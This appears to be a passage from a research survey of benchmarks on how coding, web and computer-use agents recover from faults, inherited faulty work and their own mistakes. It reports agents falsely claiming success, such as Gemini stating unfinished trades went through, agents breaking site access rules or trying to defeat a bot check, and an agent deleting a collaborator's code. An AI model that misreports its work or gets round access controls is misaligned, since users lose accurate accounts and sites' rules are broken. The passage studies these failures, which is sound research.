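*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent company Letta, presented a similar test a year earlier. Letta ran a weak model, GPT-4o mini, on Terminal-Bench, kept the failed runs, and replayed each one so that a stronger model could continue from the result. A run could be included even if the weak model never declared the task done, so some of the work it left was probably visibly broken or abandoned halfway.

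Five models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) averaged 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% when they started from the failed states, a relative drop of 57%. The second set contains only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, so its tasks are probably harder on average, which would explain some of the drop. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring both scores on the same tasks.

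The models also ranked differently in recovery than from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best model from a clean start, at 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a clean start but came first in recovery. The accompanying workshop paper, *Recovery-Bench*, concludes in its abstract that recovery is a separate ability from solving fresh tasks. Rankings have now changed in this way on two benchmarks, which makes the conclusion more credible, though each compared only five models.

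Letta handed the failed work to a new agent in three ways, giving it the altered machine alone, the machine with a summary of the earlier actions, or the machine with the full list of those actions. The altered machine alone lowered scores a good deal, the summary lowered them further, and the full list lowered them most. The models seem to have continued the earlier approach when they could see it, an effect that Letta calls context pollution. *ContinuityBench* varies the same handoff information for tasks that were interrupted partway.

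These results are for models from 2025, which later systems have overtaken. On the 21 Terminal-Bench tasks in *SWE-Residual*, five models from 2026 averaged 46.7% from a clean start and 19.7% from the faulty one, a proportional fall of 58%, almost the same as in 2025. The close match is partly coincidence, because the two studies used different tasks and different earlier agents. But it provides no evidence that models that improved on fresh tasks also got better at continuing another agent's failed work.

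### Bugs that agents write themselves

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts from its own faulty work. The researchers searched 35 open-source projects for pairs of changes in which the second fixed a defect that the first had introduced. The median time between the two changes was 88 days. In one pair, the developers of the testing tool Pytest changed how it detects a certain kind of folder. The change passed review, and 23 days later a regression surfaced for users of another popular set-up.

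This gave 212 tasks. The agent gets the code from before the first change and a description of that change, but is not told about the later defect. The researchers then run the tests for the requested change and the tests that came with the later repair. They say an agent shows foresight if it passes both sets.

Eleven models completed the requested change in 60.7% of cases on average, but only 14.8% of attempts passed both sets of tests. About three quarters of the solutions that made the requested change still contained the defect. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed both sets in 24.5% of attempts. One task asked the models to swap the order of two operations in a Python library. The new order makes the code read a generator's output twice, but a generator yields its values only once. All eleven models missed the problem, which was later fixed with one line. As with faulty tool results,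 the models did worse when the problem produced no error. Their foresight score was 12.5% where the defect silently gives a wrong answer and 18.5% where it makes the program raise an error.

Patel and colleagues then described the defect to five of the models and asked them to repair it. The models succeeded 91.2% of the time, whereas their average foresight score was 19.9%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the foresight score also requires the agent to complete the original change, which these five did about 75% of the time. But without the description, they passed only 28% of the later repair's tests. Most of the difference must come from noticing the defect, since the models could usually repair it once it was described.

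A low score here doesn't show that agents are worse than people. The study includes only tasks where a human developer made the mistake and the change was merged anyway, so the original developers would all score zero. It also doesn't measure recovery in the sense used elsewhere, because nobody plants a fault and the agent has no existing wrong result to find. The study is relevant to recovery because agents often hand over flawed work as finished, and the states in *SWE-Residual* come from such work.

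Asking for more care helped some models. A prompt to consider unstated edge cases raised GPT-5.6 Sol's foresight score from 18.4% to 31.6% and barely affected how often it completed the original task. The same prompt lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score from 17.0% to 13.7%. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its finished work with the built-in review command, its foresight score rose to 24.1%, but its completion rate fell from 84.4% to 69.8% because the review led it to break things that worked.

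### Changing the code during a run

Few published studies plant a bug in the code while an agent is working on it. The closest, *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), inserts wrong edits into a repair in progress. It uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source projects. For each task, a separate agent writes a small, plausible edit, about seven lines long on average, that conflicts with the correct repair. The researchers check that the edit alone doesn't solve the task, that the reference solution does, and that the two together fail, so an agent can't succeed by adding the right fix on top of the bad edit.

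The researchers insert the edit into the repository when the agent first reads or changes nearby code, with a message that presents it as the user's own change. By default, they try this up to three times per run. Averaged over three runs per task, the solve rate across nine models was 7.7 percentage points lower with the edits than without them. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%.

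Three controls help show what causes the loss. Sending the message without the edit changed four models' scores by between −2.0 and +3.0 points. Making the edit without the message, a silent fault, lowered all four models' scores by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Harmless edits that agreed with the task lowered seven models' scores by an average of 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for conflicting edits. The wrong code therefore explains most of the loss, and little of it comes from interruption or politeness towards the user.

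Tan and colleagues also examined runs in which a model failed with the edits on a task it had solved without them. In 63.3% of these, the conflicting code was still active at the end. MiniMax and DeepSeek models mostly left it in, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replaced it with a wrong fix of its own. This resembles the contrast between GPT-6 Sol and the other agents in *SWE-Residual*. The size of the loss is very different, though, perhaps because the agent in *SWE-Touch* has a few bad lines to deal with in a repair it is doing itself, while in *SWE-Residual* someone else has decided what the whole solution looks like.

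Most other studies that intervene in the middle of a coding run change something other than the correctness of the code. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's state partway through a task and continues from it twice, once undisturbed and once after a collaborator edits a file, a tool changes its interface, or the user revises the goal. These updates are legitimate, so the agent should adapt to them rather than repair them as it would a bug. All 17 systems did worse after an update. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the undisturbed continuations and 24.79% of the updated ones. When its undisturbed continuation succeeded, the updated one succeeded only 30.2% of the time.

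The second figure comes from a stricter test, in which the agent must also preserve other people's valid work after an update and, in some scenarios, recheck the current evidence before it finishes. In one case, a collaborator added an interface to the web framework Django while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug there. The agent used the new interface at first and then deleted it. All 39 original tests passed, but the run counted as a failure because the collaborator's work was gone. This agent kept too little of the existing work, unlike the agents in *SWE-Residual*, which kept too much of what they inherited. Agents could avoid both errors by checking what the code is for before deciding whether to keep it.

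Huang and colleagues also tested ways to help five of the systems after an update. In four of them, deleting the conversation from before the update raised the score more than announcing the update or letting the agent refresh its view of the current state did. That fits Letta's finding that a full record of earlier actions gives the worst results.

Agents rarely miss a fault in the environment that produces an error message. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put twelve kinds of obstacle in the way of code repairs, such as a source folder that the agent could not write to. When only outside help could restore progress, agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, but in a third of them they continued until their budget ran out. They recognised the obstacles easily, as with the explicit errors in ToolMaze, but had more trouble deciding to stop. Some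 mid-run interventions are meant to help, such as the system in *Wink* (2026), which sends corrections to coding agents that go off course.

### Is an inherited state an injected fault?

One could object that *SWE-Residual* and Recovery-Bench don't belong with fault injection, because an injected error is controlled and enters during the run. Here the error exists before the agent's first step, and no researcher chose it. The agent has never seen a correct version of the code that it could return to. The inherited state also contains a good deal of correct work, which gives the agent a head start.

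The last point changes how to read the fault gap. In ToolMaze, a faulted run involves all the work of a clean run plus handling a fault. An agent that inherits a nearly finished job should, in principle, have less to do, and might well beat its clean score by keeping the good parts and repairing the rest. If so, the clean score is too low a baseline, and the gap understates how much performance the agents lost. However, finding a subtle mistake in a thousand lines of unfamiliar code can take longer than writing the code.

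In DeepSWE, the agent can discard all the inherited changes with a simple command and redo the task from the original code on the same budget. An agent that always did so would score about as well as from a clean start. The damage is therefore always repairable, and the whole gap between faulty and clean starts comes from agents that didn't see a need to start over or chose not to. Agents can't recover this way from a permanent tool failure with no substitute, or from some Terminal-Bench states, where the earlier agent may have altered a machine in ways that are hard to reverse.

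Experiments with inherited faulty work resemble those with injected silent faults. In both, the same agent attempts the same task twice under the same tests, with only one difference between the runs. No error message appears in the faulty run, so the agent has to find out from the request and the code that something is wrong.

Inherited states also resemble the errors agents make more closely than an injected fault such as a price of −$50 does. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed command-line runs by models from 2025, without injected faults. Half of the runs had made the decisive mistake by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12. The first outward sign of failure came at about step 16.

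That more realistic setup is also less controlled. The harmless edits in *SWE-Touch* show that agents cope well with outside changes as long as the changes are correct. Li and colleagues have no matching condition in which the inherited work is correct but unfinished, so it is unclear how much of the 20 to 50 points comes from errors in the earlier work and how much from taking over any half-done job.

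## Web agents when pages fail, change or block access

A web agent works in a browser, on pages that someone else runs. Those pages can load slowly, have their buttons moved or require a login halfway through a task, whereas a coding agent's files usually stay as the agent left them. At each step the web agent receives the current page as a screenshot, a text list of the visible elements, or both. It replies with one action, such as clicking a button, filling in a field or going back, which the harness performs in the browser. The run ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches its step limit.

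Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, sort web faults by the stage of interaction they disturb. A fault can change what the page shows, what a control does, or whether an action takes effect. Their benchmark leaves out a fourth class, barriers such as paywalls that block access to the page. Agents also make mistakes on pages that work normally. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, injected no faults and measured how often an agent returned to a human demonstrator's path after leaving it. They call this the "recovery rate" and report 0.36 and 0.31 for two agents.

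### Changed layouts, changed controls and failed clicks

Bai and colleagues generated ten working websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email system, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Each agent attempts every task on the clean site and under each of six faults. Scripts check for milestones after every action, and the score is the share of milestones reached. Unfinished runs can earn partial credit, so the score is more lenient than a recovery rate based on finished tasks. The table shows averages over eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

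| Setting | Stage disturbed | Checkpoints passed (%) | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | – | 54 | 62 |
| Cluttered page code with hidden decoys | What the page shows | 50 | 64 |
| Rotated, resized and shifted elements | What the page shows | 46 | 64 |
| 35% of actions fail at random | Whether an action takes effect | 46 | 67 |
| Pop-up windows | Whether an action takes effect | 43 | 73 |
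| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | What a control does | 31 | 87 |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | What a control does | 26 | 91 |

The layout, code and button changes are in place from the start, while the random failures and pop-ups occur during the run. Human testers passed every checkpoint in all seven settings. They needed 7.0 steps on the clean site and 10.3 when actions failed at random, close to the 10.8 steps (7.0 / 0.65) that repeating each failed action would take.

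Retrying can get past a random failure, but it doesn't help when a button has been changed to need a double-click, because a single click only selects the item. When the page gave no notice of this change, 96% of runs contained identical actions in a row, compared with 58% on the clean site, and one run repeated the same action 92 times. Stating the rule on the page raised the score by only five points. The agents seem to have treated a permanent change as a temporary failure.

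The agents also claimed more successes than they achieved, even on the clean site. With changed buttons, actual successes fell sharply while claims fell much less, and the ratio of claimed to actual successes reached 5.3. *WebPageBench* (2026), which can swap a single control from the start and leave the rest of the task unchanged, also found that agents declare success far more often than they achieve it, judging by the log of page events.

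### Errors that a reload clears

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) puts a proxy between the agent's browser and the website. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error or add something to it, without any change to the agent or the site. The researchers can choose which address the fault affects and on which visit, so it usually occurs partway through a run. Their network error delays the page by ten seconds and then shows an error page, and their server error returns the common HTTP status code 500. In both cases they expect the agent to refresh the page, as a person would.

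They tested three existing benchmarks, each with its own agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of all tasks completed. The columns marked "with instruction" show results when the prompt had an added line telling the agent to refresh after a temporary error.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with instruction | Server error | Server error, with instruction |
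|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL (112 tasks) | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks) | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

On WebArena, the agent mostly gave up. Its average run fell from 12.6 steps to about 3 under either error, and it often immediately reported the task as infeasible. WebVoyager's harness sends the agent to Google when a page fails, which probably explains why server errors had so little effect there. The redirect did not help when the connection itself appeared to be down.

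The instruction removed almost all of the loss on WebVoyager. On WebArena, it removed about 40% of the loss from network errors and about half of that from server errors. On REAL, it tripled the number of steps after a network error, but the agent completed four tasks instead of five. The agent completed few REAL tasks even without faults, so the results with faults depend on only a handful of tasks.

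The harness also affects how well agents cope with slow pages. When Kara and colleagues delayed the scripts that make buttons work, agents that control the browser through Playwright got notably worse once the delay passed five seconds. The WebVoyager agent, which uses Selenium instead, got worse only after 30 seconds.

Agents usually closed ordinary pop-ups correctly, but they usually accepted one offering free bitcoin. GPT-4o clicked "accept" in 109 of 112 tasks and landed on a prank site, and the most careful of the three models tested clicked it in 97. Some runs then continued the task on the prank site, including one that searched it for a laptop.

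### Pages that report a false success

Newer agents still perform considerably worse when they meet faults that a competent user can work around. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built copies of seven kinds of site, such as email, shopping and share trading, and paired each of 519 tasks with one change. Some changes are in place before the page loads, such as near-identical decoy products or a hidden prerequisite. Others occur during the run, such as temporary errors or fake confirmations. The researchers judge success by the site's stored data at the end of the run, regardless of what the agent claims.

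The pass rates of six agents, including ones built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points with the changes. The agents' conditional recovery rates ranged from 32% to 60% and averaged about 51%. On a subset of 140 tasks, human participants' first-attempt pass rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4%.

Yin and colleagues label each change with the main behaviour needed to recover from it. The table gives the six agents' average pass rate for each label, with the drops calculated from unrounded figures.

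| What recovery requires | Example | Clean (%) | Changed (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a blocked path for another | An order form that returns errors | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| Checking that an action took effect | A false "Saved" message | 68 | 35 | 33 |
| Picking the right item | Decoy products | 54 | 29 | 26 |
| Revising the plan | A hidden prerequisite | 53 | 38 | 16 |
| Keeping track of progress | Shuffled lists | 49 | 35 | 14 |
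| Waiting or retrying | Slow responses | 46 | 36 | 10 |
| Finding a hidden control | A missing button | 38 | 31 | 7 |

Faults that mainly require patience lowered success by 10 points, while those that require a different path lowered it by 33. This fits the contrast between random failures and changed buttons in *StressWeb*, though the categories cover different tasks and the patience category includes only about 25. The drop for hidden controls is small partly because agents rarely solved those tasks even without the fault.

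The labels also overlap. In one task under the first label, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order status. Like silent tool faults, changes of this kind report success but leave the stored data untouched. They appeared in 504 runs, and agents failed 70% of those runs.

Another run contains both a visible and a hidden fault. The user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to sell the worst-performing shares and put the proceeds into the best performer. The site returned a 503 error for the sale, and the agent sensibly moved to the advanced trading form and later tried a different type of order, which came back as "pending". The agent reported that both trades had gone through, but no sale had taken place. If every later order would also have come back as pending, the agent should have told the user that the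 sale was still pending.

The prompt told the agents to verify that the task was complete before finishing, but 54% to 85% of the runs they declared finished under a change had failed, depending on the agent. Giving agents more steps is unlikely to help much, since the agents end these runs themselves. For two of the three agents that worked only from screenshots, most failures came instead from repeating an action that did nothing.

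A page can also change after the agent looks at it but before it clicks. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests this with small pages that change while the model is deliberating. In one, a code changes from 5858 to 2860 and the agent enters the old number. In another, a banner appears above the "Continue" button and pushes it down, so the agent's click misses. The agent read the page correctly at the time, so it can catch the error only by looking again after acting.

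### Blocked pages that need another source

Many pages stay blocked however often the agent reloads them. Ordinary scores rarely reflect this, because researchers tend to remove tasks on such pages. *Back to Basics* (2026), for example, dropped 20 of the 300 tasks in *Online-Mind2Web*, a test on live sites, because nine sites blocked its agents. Yet *BrowserArena* (2025), which also studied agents on live sites, identified CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots) as one of three prominent causes of failure.

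Switching to another site counts as a recovery only if it still serves the user's request. In a run from *ClawBench* (2026), the agent had to find an apartment on Zillow and submit a rental application. It correctly identified a bot check, tried to get past it with simulated mouse and touch events, and then moved to another rental site. There it typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and went idle without choosing a listing or submitting anything.

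Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHeal*, turn this distinction into a definition. Their barriers fall into nine families:

- removed or relocated pages
- retired versions of a page or service
- outdated data
- human-verification checks
- login walls
- paywalls
- rules against bots
- legal restrictions
- lasting outages or rate limits

The agent encounters the barrier when it first tries to open the page, and the barrier remains for the whole run. If an identical copy exists elsewhere, such as an archived snapshot, the agent must answer from that copy. If only another version exists, such as a preprint of a published article, the agent may use it but must say so. If neither exists, the agent must give no answer and correctly name the barrier, or ask the user for help when only the user can open the page. A run fails if the agent breaks the access rules, for example by extracting text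 hidden behind a paywall.

The researchers built an artificial web of 161 sites and wrote 225 requests for it. Each request comes in three versions: one with no barrier, one with a barrier and a legitimate substitute, and one with a barrier and no legitimate substitute, though there may be misleading look-alikes. The look-alikes have different values from the original, so a wrong answer can be traced to its source. A second set replays 180 barriers recorded from real websites.

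The table gives percentages for four of the thirteen models and the average for all thirteen. "Recovery" is the share of recoverable tasks in which the agent got the information from a legitimate copy or version without breaking the rules. "Honest stop" is the share of unrecoverable tasks in which it responded correctly.

| Model | Success, no barrier | Success, barrier | Recovery | Honest stop | Recovery, real-site replay |
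|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.6 | 55.8 | 48.7 | 78.2 | 95.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9 | 56.9 | 27.6 | 88.0 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9 | 57.8 | 52.0 | 68.4 | 80.7 |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 99.1 | 27.1 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 71.6 |
| Average of 13 | 89.4 | 43.7 | 35.2 | 58.0 | 70.1 |

Half of the blocked tasks on the artificial web have no legitimate solution. An agent that always stopped and correctly named the barrier would score 50%, which is higher than eight of the thirteen models scored. Claude Haiku 5.5's high score comes mostly from stopping honestly on the unrecoverable tasks, since it found a substitute in barely a quarter of the recoverable ones. MiniMax found substitutes more often but stopped honestly in only about a fifth of the unrecoverable tasks, and its overall score was less than half of Claude Haiku 5.5's.

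Recovery was about twice as high on the real-site replays (70.1%) as on the artificial web (35.2%). The artificial web is harder by design, because its main search engine ranks look-alikes near the top and lists valid copies only in specialised places such as archives. On the real web, searching for an article's title is often enough to find a copy. Liu and colleagues pool results for the nine families, so these rates don't show whether a paywall is harder to get round than a dead link.

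### What recovery costs

The agents in *AgentHeal* typically needed 3 to 5 steps when there was no barrier. When there was a barrier and a legitimate substitute, they averaged between 7 and 26 steps, depending on the model, although reaching a substitute on the artificial web takes only 4.2 requests on average. Most agents took more steps when no substitute existed. DeepSeek averaged more than 37 steps on those tasks, many of them futile retries and searches, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed below 10 with or without a substitute.

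Some agents also broke rules, in 11.0% of runs on the artificial web and 17.7% of the real-site replays. MiniMax broke them in 42.1% of its replays. A recovery rate that ignored how the agent got the answer would count some of these runs as successes.

Instructions also helped on the artificial web, though less completely than the instruction to refresh did on WebVoyager. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek the access rules and a checklist for its final report, its recovery rate rose from 52.0% to 62.7% and its rate of honest stops from 68.4% to 82.7%. Its success rate with a barrier was still 26 percentage points lower than without one. An agent can reload a page in one step, but to find another source it has to work out where a copy might be and check that it is the right one.

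## Computer-use agents placed in a wrong state

A computer-use agent works step by step from screenshots, as many web agents do, but it operates a whole desktop with mouse and keyboard. Many of these agents can also run commands in a terminal. The desktop may have a spreadsheet, an email program and a file manager open at once, each with its own files and settings, but a screenshot shows only what is in front.

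Researchers can test how an agent recovers from a wrong action, such as changing a setting, closing a file or ordering the wrong quantity. The computer works normally in these tests, unlike in tests of external faults such as a web page that fails to load. The agent has to notice the mistake and then either undo it or find another way to finish the task.

### Why a wrong action is hard to see and to undo

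A wrong action often leaves a normal-looking screen. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to create five events with invitees in a shared web calendar but opened the desktop's calendar program instead. All five events appeared on the screen, but the shared calendar stayed empty and nobody received an invitation. In the 619 failed runs that the researchers labelled, the median delay between the mistake and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps. In about 60% of these runs, that sign came only at the last step. The agents kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, so by then the screenshot of the mistake could be gone from their context.

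Undoing the action can be harder still. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions in desktop software into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. An agent can reverse a formatting change. It can't unsend a mistaken notification, but it can compensate by sending a cancellation. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that miscounted ten award categories as nine and bought nine trophies, a purchase they class as irreversible.

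A browser has a back button, but most desktop programs have no equivalent that covers every change. Bang and colleagues report that 87% of the tasks in OSWorld, a widely used desktop benchmark, take place outside the browser. Researchers can reset a test machine to a saved copy, but an agent on a user's own computer usually can't.

### Steering an agent off course

Bang and colleagues replay a successful run to a state partway through, the target state. They hand the computer to a second agent built on the same model, which they prompt to do something unrelated to the task that changes the screen completely. The tested agent then takes over. The recovery distance is the number of steps from the wrong state back to the target, and the study uses distances of one and five. For a distance of one, they allowed GPT-5.4 two steps to create the wrong state because it nearly always began by taking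 a screenshot.

The tasks come from OSWorld, which runs on Linux, and WindowsAgentArena. Three of the five models are general-purpose (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B), and the other two, EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had further training for computer use. The researchers discarded most of the possible test points. The table shows how many remained at each stage for OSWorld at distance one.

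| Agent | Possible test points | Run succeeded in three replays | Task failed after the detour | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,733 | 1,921 | 1,335 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,749 | 1,912 | 334 | 120 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 790 | 574 | 397 | 120 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 1,259 | 924 | 314 | 120 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 1,277 | 227 | 133 | 60 |

To save money, the researchers took only 600 of GPT-5.4's 1,912 replayable points into the detour stage. They removed detours that barely changed the screen, then drew the final samples at random.

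Each agent therefore has its own test set, taken from tasks it had already solved. A quarter of UI-TARS's samples are browser tasks and none are spreadsheet tasks. EvoCUA has no browser tasks, and 38% of its samples involve presentation slides. The models' recovery rates differ partly because they were tested on different tasks.

### How often the agents returned

In the first test, the agent continued the task with its usual prompt and the full history. The table shows the percentage of OSWorld samples in which the agent returned to the target state, by the number of steps allowed.

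| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 7.8 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The three general-purpose models did worse with more steps, probably because their prompt told them to finish the task and didn't ask them to go back. An agent with ten steps could close the unwanted window, pass through the target state and carry on. The final screen would then no longer match the target, and the run would count as a failure. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents lack both the ability and the tendency to recover without help. The falling rates are at least as consistent with some agents repairing the damage and moving on.

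In the second test, the prompt told the agent that an error had occurred, showed it a screenshot of the target state and instructed it to return there. This raised the return rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks. The general-purpose models gained much more than the two specialised models. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back. The study can't test this directly, since the specialised models also differ from the others in size and origin.

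They report exact guided rates at both distances for the two specialised models, each tested with four combinations of output length and randomness. In these tests, the agent also got a summary of the steps that had led to the target.

| Agent | Returned, distance one (%) | Returned, distance five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.0–4.4 | 4.8–20.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.7–31.7 | 13.3–26.7 |

UI-TARS recovered less often after a longer detour, but EvoCUA did not. With 60 samples and a rate near 25%, the standard error is about 6 points, so the drop for UI-TARS could be partly chance. Most of EvoCUA's higher range comes from a single setting. EvoCUA also returned more often on WindowsAgentArena, in 14% to 20% of samples at distance one.

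These rates also depend on judging whether an agent has really returned to the target state, which people find difficult. Pairs of annotators agreed on 82% of samples. Their Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.45, usually regarded as moderate. When the researchers' automatic check and a GPT-5.4 judge disagreed, the annotators agreed with the automatic check only 54% of the time.

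### Whether going back helps to finish the task

Bang and colleagues used 83 failed runs by EvoCUA to estimate how much perfect recovery would help. They replayed each run to a chosen point, so that the agent didn't have to undo anything, and let the agent continue from there up to five times. Every restart point within the run led to more successes than starting over, and the advantage was largest when the agent had few attempts.

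The results were much weaker when the agents had to return to an earlier point by themselves. A separate language model checked for errors and chose the point, and the agent had ten steps to reach it. Success on OSWorld rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS and from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA. These are averages of two runs, and several of the changes are smaller than the variation between runs.

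Returning to almost the right state can do harm, because the agent continues as if it had returned exactly. In one run, the task was to change a document's font to Times New Roman, and the target state had the font list open. After the recovery attempt, a terminal covered the window and the list was no longer visible, but the agent still scrolled down to look for the font.

### Errors that agents made themselves

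Hu and colleagues collected errors that agents made on their own instead of planting them. They built long workflows from the tasks in MyPCBench, a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications for email, banking, shopping and other uses. The result of one task in a workflow is an input to the next. They had run every workflow in advance, so they knew the correct value at each step and could trace a failure to its root cause, the first wrong action that the agent never undid. Experts then repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so each test contains one error.

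Each agent continues its own failed runs from a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause. It gets the task and the recorded history but no warning, and can take up to 100 more steps. The awareness rate is the share of runs in which a language model, reading the agent's first three pieces of reasoning, decides that the agent has recognised a problem in the earlier work. Another judge checks the result against a list of requirements. The partial score is the weighted share of requirements met, and a task counts as completed only if one of three runs meets all of them. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across the six starting points.

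| Agent | Test states | Aware of the error | Partial score | Task completed | Completed from a clean start (original tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3 | 54.9–68.5 | 18.9–25.5 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0 | 24.0–48.1 | 0.0–7.7 | 68.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5 | 33.1–41.7 | 7.4–23.1 | 66.9 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7 | 16.1–27.1 | 2.3–6.4 | 18.1 |
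| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14.3–25.8 | 2.1–8.4 | 0.0–1.2 | 9.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1 | 3.4–6.0 | 0.0–0.9 | 5.1 |

More capable agents were not consistently better at noticing their errors. Kimi-K3 completes two thirds of the original tasks from a clean start but noticed fewer of its errors than OpenCUA-72B, which completes one in twenty. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a stronger agent's remaining errors are probably subtler. The strongest agents also failed least, so there were few states to test them on. Claude's best completion rate, 7.7%, would be one state out of 13.

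The last column comes from the shorter original tasks, so subtracting the recovery rates from it does not give a fault gap. The test states also come only from workflows the agent had failed, and it would probably fail some of these again from a clean start.

Low awareness is partly a result of the test design. Hu and colleagues start every test at or before the point where the error became evident in the original run, so the agent has to doubt work that may still look fine. An agent also counts as unaware if it notices the problem only after its first three pieces of reasoning.

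Noticing the error helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, single runs passed the final check 15.6% of the time when the agent had noticed the error and 12.2% when it had not. Many agents that noticed the error left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

These single-run rates don't fit well with the completion rates in the table, which average about 7%. If the table counts success in any of three runs, its rates should be at least as high as the single-run rates. The two figures may come from different checkers. The language model that judged completion was somewhat strict, passing 18.8% of 80 tasks compared with 25.0% for human judges. In one passage, Hu and colleagues describe the table's measure as success in all three runs, which would account for the difference.

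### How recovery depends on the type of error

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on shorter tasks. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 test cases based on failures of 12 agents on OSWorld. Every tested agent faces the same cases, whichever agent made the original mistake. The tested agent takes over 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps after the error, and its first piece of reasoning shows whether it is aware of the error. The table gives percentages for six of the agents.

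| Agent | Aware of the error | Completed, depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0 | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 34.6 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 |

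In their description of the method, Bu and colleagues include the wrong action in the depth 0 replay. In their description of the experiments, depth 0 contains only correct steps. If the second description is right, depth 0 is a control without any error, a single wrong action lowers completion by 5 to 13 points for these agents, and four further steps in the wrong direction lower it more.

The two agents that use GPT-5.1 noticed errors about equally often, but one completed more than twice as many tasks. In that agent, GPT-5.1 plans and a separate model, Jedi-7B, finds the right place to click. The agent with Jedi-7B was already more than twice as successful as the other at depth 0, and both lost about half of their successes between depth 0 and depth 5. More accurate clicking would explain most of the difference, although Bu and colleagues conclude that dividing the work lets the agent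 recover from the errors it notices.

Agents recovered more often from slips than from wrong decisions. Averaged over the tested agents, completion was 45.4% after a typing error and 43.1% after a click on the wrong button, but 12.7% after the agent had worked on the wrong file or cell range and 16.7% after it had misunderstood the goal. Wrong decisions also caused most of the longer failures in Hu and colleagues' data, where planning and perception errors account for 57.3% of root causes and errors in carrying out an action for 19.1%. *CUADebug* (2026), which analyses OSWorld failures mostly by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, attributes 53.9% of them to reasoning or control.

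### One error, step by step

In one of Bu and colleagues' cases, an agent has to install a code editor extension from a VSIX file on the computer.

1. The agent opens the editor's Extensions view, which is correct.
2. The view is now open, but the agent doesn't register the change and decides to click the Extensions icon again. It opens the File menu by mistake.
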